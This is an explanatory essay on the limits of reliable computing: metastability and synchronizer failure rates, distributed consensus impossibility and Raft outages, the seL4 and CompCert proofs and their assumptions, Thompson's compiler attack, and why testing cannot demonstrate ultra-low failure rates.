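dV/dt = V/τ, and therefore V(t) = V₀e^(t/τ)

V₀ is the difference when the switch opens. The time constant τ is shorter if the inverters amplify strongly and have little electric charge to move. Errors in a chaotic system grow in the same exponential way. The flip-flop has effectively settled once V reaches some voltage V₁, about 0.1 volts, which happens at the time

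t = τ ln(V₁/V₀)

This takes 11.5τ if V₀ is a millionth of a volt, and 23τ if V₀ is a hundred-thousandth of that. The time has no upper bound, because V₀ can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Nobody knows V₀ on a particular occasion, but we can calculate the chance of a long delay. A flip-flop is still undecided after time t only if V₀ was between −V₁e^(−t/τ) and V₁e^(−t/τ). If all starting values between −V₁ and V₁ are equally likely, the chance of this is e^(−t/τ), which is about 1 in 22,000 after 10τ and 1 in 485 million after 20τ.

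An undecided output is worse than a wrong one. In a circuit where 0 volts means 0 and 5 volts means 1, some parts may read an output of 2.5 volts as 0 and others as 1. The computer can then carry out parts of two different actions.

### How engineers came to accept the problem

Charles Molnar encountered the problem in 1963 while designing the LINC, a computer for biology laboratories. In *Metastability Lecture*, he recalled in 1992 that an outside signal could make the LINC skip an instruction by advancing its instruction counter one extra step. If the signal changed just as the clock ticked, some digits of the counter changed and others did not. Going from 01111 to 10000, for example, requires all five digits to change, so a partial change could send the computer to an instruction that nobody intended. The designers followed the textbooks and added a synchronizer, a flip-flop that sampled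 the signal first so that every digit would respond to the same value, but the computer still sometimes lost control.

Others had noticed the difficulty earlier. Ginosar dates the first mathematical analysis to 1952, and Lamport wrote in a note about *On the Glitch Phenomenon* that engineers had understood the problem in the 1950s and then forgotten it. *Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4, The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem* (1974), a report by Washington University's Computer Systems Laboratory, describes how Molnar's colleagues rediscovered it in 1965. They tried increasingly elaborate circuits, which often hid the problem but never solved it.

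Few people outside the laboratory believed them. Ivor Catt published a short note on the problem in 1966, though the journal's editor told Catt he was quite sure the problem did not exist. According to Molnar, one reviewer argued that every expert would already know about such an important problem, and added, "I'm an expert and I don't know about it".

Photographs helped to change this. Thomas Chaney had captured malfunctioning flip-flops on an oscilloscope, and in December 1971 his colleagues showed the pictures to US Defense Department research contractors. Their interest led to a workshop in April 1972, where participants presented evidence of failures in the computers that routed messages on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and in commercial machines made by Honeywell and Digital Equipment Corporation.

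Chaney and Molnar (1973), in *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits*, published several of the photographs. Some show a flip-flop's output hovering between the voltages for 0 and 1, and others show it swinging back and forth several times before settling. The photographs showed that ordinary flip-flops could take longer than their normal switching time to settle, but only the theory implied that no fixed wait would always be enough. Chaney and Molnar knew of no commercial flip-flop whose specifications would let a designer predict how often it would fail as a synchronizer.

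The mathematical argument took longer to reach readers. A leading computer engineering journal rejected Lamport and Palais's paper in 1976 because, according to Lamport, the reviewers could not follow the mathematics. *Science* later rejected his paper on Buridan's ass, which one reviewer thought might be an elaborate joke.

### Calculating the failure rate

The usual synchronizer today has two flip-flops in series. The first samples the outside signal and may become metastable. The second samples the first one's output a clock cycle later, when it has almost certainly settled. If the first settles on the old value, it picks up the new one at the next tick. The rest of the computer therefore receives a clear 0 or 1, and the only uncertainty is whether the change arrives one cycle earlier or later. The synchronizer fails if the first flip-flop is still metastable when the second samples it.

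Three steps give the average time between failures:

1. Let T_W be the length of the short window around each clock tick in which a change in the signal can make the flip-flop metastable. If the clock ticks F_C times a second, the windows take up a fraction T_W F_C of the time. A signal that changes F_D times a second, at moments unrelated to the clock, therefore causes metastability T_W F_C F_D times a second.
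2. If the flip-flop has time S to settle, the chance that it is still undecided at the end is e^(−S/τ). The synchronizer therefore fails T_W F_C F_D e^(−S/τ) times a second on average.
3. The mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the inverse of this rate:

MTBF = e^(S/τ) / (T_W F_C F_D)

In Ginosar's first example, τ is 10 picoseconds (a picosecond is 10⁻¹² seconds) and T_W is 20 picoseconds. The clock runs at 1 GHz, or a billion ticks a second, and the data changes 100 million times a second. One change in 50 falls inside a window, so the flip-flop becomes metastable two million times a second. It has one clock cycle to settle, which is 1,000 picoseconds, or 100τ. Since e^100 is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, the MTBF is 1.3 × 10³⁷ seconds, or 4.3 × 10²⁹ years. The chance of a failure in a period as long as the age of the universe is about 3 in 10²⁰.

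The second example is a chip at low voltage and high temperature, with τ at 100 picoseconds and T_W at 200. The clock is the same, and the data changes only 1,000 times a second, so the flip-flop becomes metastable just 200 times a second. But one cycle is now only 10τ, and two flip-flops are no longer enough. Each further flip-flop adds another cycle of settling time and multiplies the MTBF by e^10, or about 22,000:

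| Flip-flops in a row | Time to settle | MTBF of one synchronizer | MTBF of 1,000 synchronizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 nanosecond | 110 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 3 | 2 nanoseconds | 28 days | 40 minutes |
| 4 | 3 nanoseconds | 1,690 years | 1.7 years |

The last column matters because a large chip may contain many synchronizers, and a thousand of them fail a thousand times as often as one. In the first example, a thousand synchronizers would still average 4.3 × 10²⁶ years between failures. In the second, they would average less than two years, even with four flip-flops each. Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a 2 GHz clock with τ at 35 picoseconds. The MTBF rises from 42 milliseconds to 8 hours and then to 621 years as the designer adds stages, but a chip with 600 of the 621-year synchronizers would fail about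 once a year.

Failures come at random, so a device with an MTBF of 1,690 years can fail at any time. Over ten years of use, it has about a 0.6% chance of failing at least once. A manufacturer that sold a million such devices, each with one synchronizer, could expect about 590 failures a year.

The term e^(−S/τ) never reaches zero, however long the flip-flop has to settle, so no synchronizer can rule out failure. But designers can calculate the failure rate and allow enough settling time to make it negligible compared with the rate of other faults. Often the extra delay does little harm. Lamport's example is a computer that checks whether a device needs attention. It can wait a few instructions before deciding whether to respond, instead of deciding after the current one.

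The calculation is reliable only if its parameters are right, especially τ, which appears in the exponent. If τ in the first example were 30 picoseconds instead of 10, the MTBF would fall from 4.3 × 10²⁹ years to less than 5 years, and a chip with a thousand such synchronizers would fail about every two days. Ginosar warns that manufacturing variations can make τ several times larger than simulations predict, and that low voltage or extreme temperatures can increase it by several orders of magnitude. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) describes models that include such variations and give the MTBF as a range.

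Wiring delays also reduce the time a flip-flop has to settle. If wiring and other delays used up 200 picoseconds of each cycle in the second example, the MTBF with four flip-flops would fall from 1,690 years to about 4 years. Ginosar reports that many synchronizers have failed because designers placed the flip-flops too far apart.

Nobody can confirm an MTBF of 10²⁹ years by waiting for failures, but engineers can make metastability common in the laboratory. They connect a flip-flop to two clocks with slightly different frequencies, so that the data repeatedly changes at almost the same moment as the sampling clock. They then measure how long the flip-flop takes to settle and use the exponential law to estimate the chance of much longer delays. The estimate depends on the law holding far beyond the measured range. The Washington University report says measured settling times usually follow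 the law, but the simple model does not explain flip-flops that oscillate. It also cites one analysis in which realistic noise made almost no difference and another in which noise could have a large effect.

Long delays are also hard to observe in chip tests because they are so rare. *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (2026) reports tests of a chip that corrects sudden drops in its supply voltage, but the tests leave out prolonged metastability. Even if every sample had started a metastable episode, the estimated chance of an episode lasting long enough to be seen was below about 1 in 10¹³, so observing one would have taken too much expensive measuring time.

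A long MTBF also does not protect a system that uses synchronizers incorrectly. Ginosar describes an interplanetary spacecraft that had passed a year of ground tests when its power supply burned out. Its designers had sent one outside signal through two parallel synchronizers. When one settled on 1 and the other on 0, the control logic entered an inconsistent state and switched on too many units at once. Adding more flip-flops to both synchronizers would not solve the problem, because each can produce a valid output and the two can still disagree. The designer has to synchronize the signal once and send the result to every part that needs it.

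### Waiting for the decision

A clockless computer has no deadline for deciding which of two signals came first. It starts the next step only when its arbiter, the circuit that makes the decision, has settled. In 1966, engineers at Washington University described such a design, which detected whether a flip-flop was still between 0 and 1 and held up the processes involved until the flip-flop had settled. The average wait is short, so the computer loses little speed. But Lamport points out that if a faulty component loses the one pulse that signals the decision, the whole computer stops.

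A computer that waits for its arbiter to decide never acts on an undecided signal, but it may miss a deadline. If a clockless brake controller must respond within ten milliseconds, there is a tiny chance that its arbiter will take longer.

### Circuits that contain metastability

Some circuits must respond within a few nanoseconds and cannot wait even one cycle for a synchronizer. *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026) notes that no digital circuit can reliably avoid or resolve metastability. But engineers can design circuits that keep it from spreading to outputs that do not depend on the undecided bit.

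The lecture notes *Metastability* explain the method with a third value, M, for a signal that may be anywhere between 0 and 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so if one input is 0, the output is 0 even if the other is M. An OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1, even if the other is M.

A multiplexer, for example, outputs input a when a selection bit s is 0, and input b when s is 1. If a and b are both 1, the output should be 1 whatever s is. But the standard circuit computes (a AND NOT s) OR (b AND s), and when s is metastable (M), both terms are M, so the output is too. Adding a third term, (a AND b), fixes this because that term is 1 regardless of s. If a and b differ, the output depends on s, so no circuit can guarantee a clear 0 or 1 when s is M.

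A designer can use such a multiplexer to save time when one bit may be metastable. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) describes a circuit that calculates the result for both possible values of the bit while a synchronizer gives the bit time to settle. The bit then selects one of the two results. If the results agree, a multiplexer with the extra term gives the right output even if the bit has not settled.

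Engineers can in principle build a containing version of any circuit that has no memory, but it may be enormous. The lecture notes show why with a circuit that checks proposed solutions to a logic puzzle. If every part of the proposed solution is set to M, a simulation of the containing version outputs a definite 0 when no solution exists and something else when one does. With a small containing circuit, one could therefore tell whether a puzzle has a solution without searching for one, and most computer scientists believe that no small circuit can do this for every such puzzle. *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (2026) cites proofs that some functions need far larger circuits to contain metastability, but also notes that for certain tasks the containing circuits perform as well as ordinary ones.

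## What computers on a network cannot know about each other

Buridan's Principle limits how quickly a device can decide, even when it receives its input directly. Computers on a network have a different difficulty because they learn about each other only from messages, which may arrive late or never. Suppose a shop's computer asks a bank's computer to charge a card and gets no answer. If the network lost the request, the shop should send it again, but if the network lost the bank's reply, a second request could charge the customer twice.

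### The two generals

The standard illustration is a puzzle that the database researcher Jim Gray named in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may be captured on the way.

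Suppose General A sends the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A does not know this, so A will not attack yet. General B therefore sends a confirmation. But B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it, so B waits for A to confirm the confirmation. The sender of each new message is in the same position.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack, even if every messenger happens to get through. Suppose the generals sometimes attack under a procedure that guarantees they only attack together, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages after which they attack. This number is at least one, because the generals have no plan to attack without communicating. The general who sent the last of these messages attacks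 without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if the enemy had captured the messenger. The other general would then have to attack too, so they would attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. Therefore, under any procedure that prevents a general from attacking alone, neither general ever attacks.

The generals can almost always attack together if they accept a small risk. A could send twenty messengers with the same order and attack regardless, while B attacks if any of them arrives. If the enemy captures each messenger with probability 1/2, independently of the others, A attacks alone about once in a million times. The shop's computer can also work without certainty, by putting the same unique number on every copy of its request and resending it until a reply arrives. The bank's computer uses the number to recognise repeats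 and charges the card only once.

### Common knowledge

In the definition that Halpern and Moses mostly use, a computer knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation compatible with what that computer has recorded so far. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses show that the generals can safely attack together only if it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first message, B knows the plan. After the confirmation, A knows that B knows it. No finite number of messages supplies all the levels.

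A puzzle about two children shows why the levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice does not know that Bob knows it, because her own forehead might be clean. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Alice then reasons that Bob would have said yes if her forehead were clean, so she says yes the second time, and so does Bob. If the father had told each child privately, without the other noticing, neither could have worked out that their own forehead was muddy.

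Messages over an unreliable link cannot replace such an announcement. Halpern and Moses prove that if any message may fail to arrive, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become so without any messages. If both generals can see the same accurate clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but no messenger can make a new plan of attack common knowledge.

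Two computers may be unable to reach common knowledge even over a link that never loses a message. Suppose every message arrives either at once or one second later, and the sender does not write the time on it. The sender must wait one second after sending to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver cannot tell whether the message was delayed, so it must wait one second after getting it to be sure that the sender is sure. Since the message may have arrived late, the sender must wait two seconds after sending to be sure that the receiver has reached that point. Each further level of one computer knowing what the other knows adds another second, and common knowledge would need infinitely many levels. But if the two share an exact clock and the message states when it was sent, the sending becomes common knowledge after one second.

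Real clocks never agree exactly, so strictly speaking no practical system can gain common knowledge of a new fact. Computers can still reach agreements because, as Halpern and Moses explain, common knowledge is necessary only for perfectly simultaneous action, which few tasks require. For example, two bank computers may record a payment several milliseconds apart, as long as their records never end up contradicting each other.

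### Crashed or slow

Agreeing eventually is easier than acting at the same moment, but a crash can still prevent it. Suppose computer X is waiting for a message from computer Y, and messages can take any length of time. X cannot distinguish a crash from a delay, because it has received nothing in either case. If X gives up after ten minutes, the message may arrive a minute later. If it never gives up and Y has crashed, it waits forever. The designer of a watchdog timer faces the same choice with a program that may be stuck or slow.

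Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no cleverer procedure avoids this problem. In their setting, each of several computers starts with a 0 or a 1, and they must all choose the same value. The theorem is that in a fully asynchronous system, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one computer may crash. The terms have exact meanings:

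- In a fully asynchronous system, computers may run arbitrarily slowly and messages may take arbitrarily long. The computers have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect a crash.
- In a deterministic protocol, a computer's present state and the message it receives, if any, completely fix what it does next.
- Agreement means that no two computers ever choose different values and that at least one computer eventually chooses. Both 0 and 1 must be possible outcomes, which rules out a protocol that always picks 0.

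The theorem holds even if the network eventually delivers every message exactly once, at most one computer crashes, and a crashed computer stops without sending false messages. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the result settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

### Why the outcome can stay open forever

The proof shows that an unlucky order of events can prevent any decision. A state of the whole system, including messages in transit, is "open" (Fischer and colleagues call it bivalent) if the computers could still choose either value, and "settled" (univalent) if only one value remains possible. The argument has three steps.

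1. **Some starting state is open.** Suppose instead that the starting values always settled the outcome. Some sets of starting values lead to 0 and others to 1. If we turn one set into another by changing one computer's value at a time, a single change must at some point switch the outcome. But that computer might crash before doing anything. The others would then behave identically whichever value it had, and they must still decide, so the outcome could not switch.
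2. **An open state can stay open while any given message gets through.** Suppose a message m is waiting for computer P, and delivering it always settled the outcome, however long we delayed it. Then there would be two states, one step apart, such that delivering m leads to 0 in the earlier state and to 1 in the later one, or the reverse. If a computer other than P takes the step between them, that step and the delivery of m can happen in either order with the same result, so the outcome would be both 0 and 1. If P takes the step, let P pause in the earlier state. The others cannot tell this pause from a crash, so they must eventually decide without P. But when P resumes, it could still receive m at once, which leads to 0, or take the other step first, which leads to 1. One of these must contradict the decision.
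3. **The delay can continue forever.** Start in an open state and repeat step 2, each time delivering the oldest message waiting for the next computer in turn. Every message arrives, but the state stays open.

No computer crashes in this endless run. The run is possible because a computer could crash, so the protocol must be able to decide even if any one computer stops. The proof does not establish how likely this order of events is, and it may be extremely unlikely on a real network. Fischer and colleagues also gave a protocol that always succeeds if more than half the computers work and any crashes happen before it starts.

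### How working systems reach agreement

Real networks deliver most messages within milliseconds, so engineers use timeouts. If a computer has sent nothing for a set time, the others treat it as crashed. In one model of such networks, a form of partial synchrony, messages may take arbitrarily long at first, but after some unknown moment every delay stays below a fixed limit. A protocol can lengthen its timeouts after each false alarm until they exceed the limit, after which only crashed computers miss them.

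Randomness offers another way around the theorem. In 1983 Michael Ben-Or published a protocol in which the computers vote in rounds, and those that see no clear result toss a coin to choose their next vote. If three computers all toss, their votes match with probability 1/4. If each round has that chance of producing agreement, the probability of no agreement after 50 rounds is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. Such a protocol finishes with probability 1, but it is not certain to finish by any particular round.

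Many practical systems instead use protocols that never let servers disagree but may stall. The best known is Leslie Lamport's Paxos. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft as an alternative that is easier to understand. Both protocols keep identical lists of commands on several servers and rely on majorities. Among five servers, any two majorities share at least one server, so two groups that have lost contact can never both have a majority.

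Raft divides time into numbered terms with at most one leader each. The leader sends new entries to the other servers and treats an entry as final once a majority has stored it. It also sends regular heartbeats, and a server that receives none for a randomly chosen time, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds, starts a new term and requests votes from the others. Each server votes only once per term, and never for a candidate whose list of entries is less up to date than its own. A candidate needs votes from a majority, and any majority includes a server that has stored the latest final entry, so a candidate without that entry cannot win.

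Slow messages can therefore cause an unnecessary election but never contradictory final entries. The random waiting times stop the servers from all standing for election at the same time and splitting the vote. When Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-server group, electing a new one consistently took more than ten seconds if the waiting times were identical. A random spread of 5 milliseconds cut the median to 287 milliseconds, and with a spread of 50 milliseconds the slowest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds.

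Paxos can also stall. *Pre-voting in distributed consensus* (2017) explains that servers may wait forever if they send too few of the messages that start a new attempt, and may keep interrupting each other if they send too many. Neither mistake can make the servers choose different values. These guarantees apply to the protocols, and the programs that implement them may still have bugs.

### A failed link among three servers

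Suppose server 3 leads a group of three in term 7, and the link between servers 1 and 3 fails. Server 2 can still reach both. Under Raft's basic rules, the following can happen:

1. Server 1 stops receiving heartbeats. It starts term 8, votes for itself and asks server 2 for its vote.
2. Server 2 refuses because its list contains an entry that server 1 missed. But it has now received a message from term 8, so it moves to that term.
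3. Server 2's next reply to server 3 carries the number 8. Server 3 steps down because its own term is out of date, and the group stops accepting new entries.
4. Server 3 stands for election in term 9 and wins with server 2's vote. Server 1 still cannot hear it, so it soon starts a higher term and the disruption begins again.

The servers never store contradictory final entries, but they may do little useful work until the link recovers. The disruption would also end if server 2 won an election, because it can reach both of the others.

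Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes a fault of this kind on 2 November 2020 at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. A partly broken switch cut one server in a group of three off from its leader but not from the other server. Repeated elections blocked all writes until the switch recovered six minutes later. Meanwhile, two database clusters could not report that their main databases were healthy, so the management software promoted replacements. A defect made the software rebuild all of a cluster's other copies after each promotion. One database was overloaded during the rebuild, and the disruption lasted 6 hours and 33 minutes.

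Ongaro and Ousterhout describe practical agreement protocols as fully available whenever a majority of servers can communicate with each other and with clients. At Cloudflare, two of the three servers could still reach each other, so Raft needs extra rules to justify that claim. One is a trial vote, in which a server checks whether it could win an election before starting a new term. Servers still receiving messages from a leader reject its request, so server 1 in the example would no longer disrupt the others.

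The trial vote can also cause a stall. Suppose that, in a group of five servers, the leader can reach only server 2, and another server has crashed. The remaining two need server 2's vote to replace the leader, but server 2 rejects their requests because it still receives the leader's heartbeats. Designers therefore add a rule that a leader must step down if it stops receiving responses from a majority.

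### GitHub's outage of October 2018

Mistakes about which computers have failed can do lasting damage. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) covers 136 failures that followed breaks in communication between computers in 25 widely used systems. Most of the failures had catastrophic effects, such as lost data.

The same month, a similar break disrupted GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) says maintenance work cut the connection between its main East Coast data centre and its East Coast network hub for 43 seconds. A program called Orchestrator, built on Raft, chose the main copy of each database. The Orchestrator servers on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still communicate and formed a majority. They treated the unreachable databases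 as failed and made copies on the West Coast the main ones.

The East Coast databases had not failed, and they held a few seconds of changes that had not reached the West Coast. One of the busiest clusters had 954 of them. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications began sending new changes to the West Coast, so each side soon had data that the other lacked. Raft had worked correctly, because a majority had agreed on which databases to use, but it did not cover their contents, which a separate system copied between sites.

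By the time engineers were ready to choose a recovery plan, the West Coast databases had taken in more than 30 minutes of new data. Switching straight back would have put that data at risk, so the engineers restored the East Coast databases from backups and copied the new data across. They also paused some services to protect the data they already had, which left more than five million notifications to other systems waiting. The service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break. GitHub reported that it lost no user data, although staff had to reconcile some of the changes by hand.

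If Orchestrator had waited a minute before acting, the connection would have returned first. But the same wait would delay recovery whenever a database really had failed. GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from automatically moving a database's main copy to another region, but still let it choose a replacement within the same region.

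## What proof and testing can show about a finished system

The damage in GitHub's outage came from a part of the system that Raft's guarantees did not cover. Anyone who relies on a proof about a machine needs to know which parts of the machine it covers. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets a written specification, and the proof can cover every input a program could receive. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tries, but it runs the real machine, including parts that nobody thought to model.

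### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls the computer's memory and decides which program runs next, so an error there can affect everything else. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers published a proof of its correctness in 2009. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *seL4* that it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. They specified in formal logic what the kernel may do in response to each request, and proved that the C code never does anything else.

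The proof has three parts:

1. Define when a state of the C program matches a state in the specification. For example, a chain of records in memory might match a simple list of waiting programs.
2. Prove that if the C code takes a step from a matching state, the specification allows a step that leads to a matching state again.
3. Prove that the two match at the start. It follows that they still match after any number of steps.

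Rice's theorem does not prevent this proof, because it only rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs, and here people worked for years on one program. The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing the tools, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. It is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

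The proof also shows that seL4 is free of several common errors, such as writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data. But seL4's developers warn that users may expect the kernel to have properties that were not proved. For instance, the 2009 specification let the kernel choose any program that was ready to run, so a kernel that always chose the same program and never ran the others would have satisfied it.

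### The CompCert compiler

The 2009 proof covered C code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. A compiler bug can make a correct program misbehave. To guard against this, Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France wrote CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq, the proof assistant later used to check the value of BB(5). In 2009 Leroy reported that the work took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years.

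The theorem is that when CompCert compiles a program that has a defined meaning under the rules of C, the machine code does only what the program allows. CompCert may refuse to compile a program, and the theorem does not cover programs that break the rules, for example by reading past the end of an array. Engineers can rule out many of these errors beforehand with a sound analyser such as Astrée.

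### What the proofs assume

The developers of seL4 publish a list of what their proof takes for granted. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main assumptions are these:

- The assembly code is correct. The version for ARM processors now has about 340 lines of it.
- The kernel has started up properly. The proof leaves out about 1,200 lines that load it and set up its first state.
- The hardware works as its manual describes, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
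- No device other than the processor and its memory controller overwrites the kernel's memory. Disks and network cards often write to memory directly, so the programs that control them need proofs of their own.
- For the separate proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every route by which information could escape.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. A program can sometimes infer a secret from how long another program takes to run. The model leaves out timing, so the conclusion holds only for the routes in the model.

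The compiler is no longer on the list for some types of processor, because an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C. The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked this proof correctly. By Gödel's second theorem, the logic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The developers still consider both assumptions far less likely to fail than those about hardware and assembly code. They argue that the list helps reviewers, who can concentrate on a few specific items instead of thousands of lines of code.

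### Where verified software has failed

Researchers have looked for errors in verified software, and their findings fit this view. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported on Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler contained an error. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown errors to compiler developers.

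CompCert had errors too, but in parts that the proof did not cover. Some were in the unverified front end, which reads the C text. In another case, CompCert produced an instruction for PowerPC processors with the number −44,432 in a field whose minimum is −32,768. The proof relied on a description of the processor that omitted this limit. After the developers fixed these errors, the Utah team tested CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding another wrong translation. It was the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

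Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a similar study in 2017 of three verified distributed systems, including Verdi, which had an implementation of Raft. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the code that connected the verified program to the network, the disk or its clients. For example, a server could lose data if it crashed while replacing its saved copy. Three bugs were in specifications. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a program could satisfy it and still charge a customer's card twice. The last two bugs were in verification tools, one of which could report success after the prover had crashed.

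The researchers searched for eight months and found no errors in the verified protocols themselves. Proof seems to eliminate errors where it applies, and the remaining bugs seem to be mostly at the boundary of what was proved. Neither study shows that the verified parts are perfect, since either search might have missed errors.

### Two kinds of model

The computer scientist Edward Lee explains the gap between a proof and a machine by distinguishing two uses of models. A scientific model has to fit the world, so a map that shows a nonexistent bridge is wrong. An engineering model describes what the world should be made to fit, so if a builder leaves out a staircase that the architect drew, the mistake is in the building.

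A processor manual is an engineering model, so a chip that doesn't match it is defective. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers incorrectly. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel offered replacements and set aside $475 million for the cost.

A proof gives certainty about a model, because its conclusion follows from the model's definitions. No proof can establish whether a particular chip fits the model, because that depends on the physical chip. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the machine departs from the model and seL4's proof no longer applies. Manufacturers can make such departures very rare, because they control how they build chips and can discard bad ones. Ordinary processors carry out billions of operations a second and often run for years without an error.

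A model of a machine's surroundings has to be a scientific one, because when pedestrians don't fit the model, it is the model that has to change. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a 2023 crash in San Francisco in which another vehicle threw a woman in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a collision, but even a valid proof that the software always did so would not have helped her.

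### Trusting the tools

Even if the source code is correct, somebody may have tampered with the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such an attack in a 1984 lecture. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that lets the attacker in.
2. Change it again so that whenever it translates the source code of the compiler, it adds both changes to the new compiler.
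3. Install the altered compiler and delete the changes from its source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean, so reading it does not reveal the changes. But anyone who builds a new compiler from that source has to use the old compiler, which puts the changes back. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

David Wheeler showed how to detect the attack with a second, independent compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler and T the independent one. The investigator first uses T to translate A's source code, which produces a compiler B. B's machine code differs from A's because T translates differently, but B should behave as A's source code specifies. The investigator then uses B to translate A's source code again. If A has not been tampered with and was built by translating its own source code, the result should match A bit for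 bit, because A and B are then translations of the same program and should give the same output for the same input. If A contains Thompson's changes, the result will lack them and so differ from A.

An attacker would have to tamper with T in a matching way to escape detection. The method also requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input. It shows that A corresponds to its source code but not that the code is harmless, so somebody still has to read the source code.

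### How much a test without failures shows

Testing can reveal faults in the chips, compilers and operating environments that a proof leaves out. To see how much a test without failures shows, suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which equals 0.05 when λt = ln 20, or about 3.

If the true failure rate were above 3/t per hour, a test of t hours would end without a failure less than 5% of the time. A tester who has seen no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 3/t. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the limit is about one failure per 333 hours. The same rule covers independent trials, so if a language model gave 3,000 answers without showing some rare behaviour, the tester could say with the same confidence that the behaviour occurs in at most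 about 1 in 1,000 answers to questions of that kind.

Regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show a rate that low, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one unit. Testing a thousand units at once would still take 342 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. If the programmers then fixed the fault, the corrected program would strictly be a new one, and the count would start again.

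In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. One proposal was to chart how the failure rate fell as programmers fixed faults and extend the curve to 10⁻⁹, but that is far below any rate anyone had measured, and nothing guarantees that the curve keeps its shape. Engineers can calculate metastability rates far too low to observe because a physical law relates short delays to long ones, but no comparable law relates a program's common failures to its rare ones.

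Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean test should lead someone to expect. Suppose the tester begins with no preference among possible failure rates. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

If nothing else is known about it, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of failing in the next hour is about 1 in 1,000, and it would need about a billion hours without failure to bring this down to one in a billion. A tester who starts with a strong belief that the program is good needs fewer hours, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered what might justify such a belief, including careful development, experience with similar programs and formal proof,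 and judged that none of these could support a figure like one in a billion.

A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can demonstrate this before it enters service. Aviation regulators largely accept this, and they assess software by how its developers specified, reviewed and tested it, without assigning it a numerical failure rate.

### Programs that fail together

A designer can combine several less reliable units to try to reach a very low failure rate. This works well against random hardware faults, but identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two navigation units with the same software. When a number became too large for the 16 bits reserved for it, both units shut down, the backup first and the active one within a tenth of a second. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.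 The software came from Ariane 4, whose slower flight had kept the number small enough.

Separate teams might make different mistakes. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together on one in 100 million. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, all from the same specification. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

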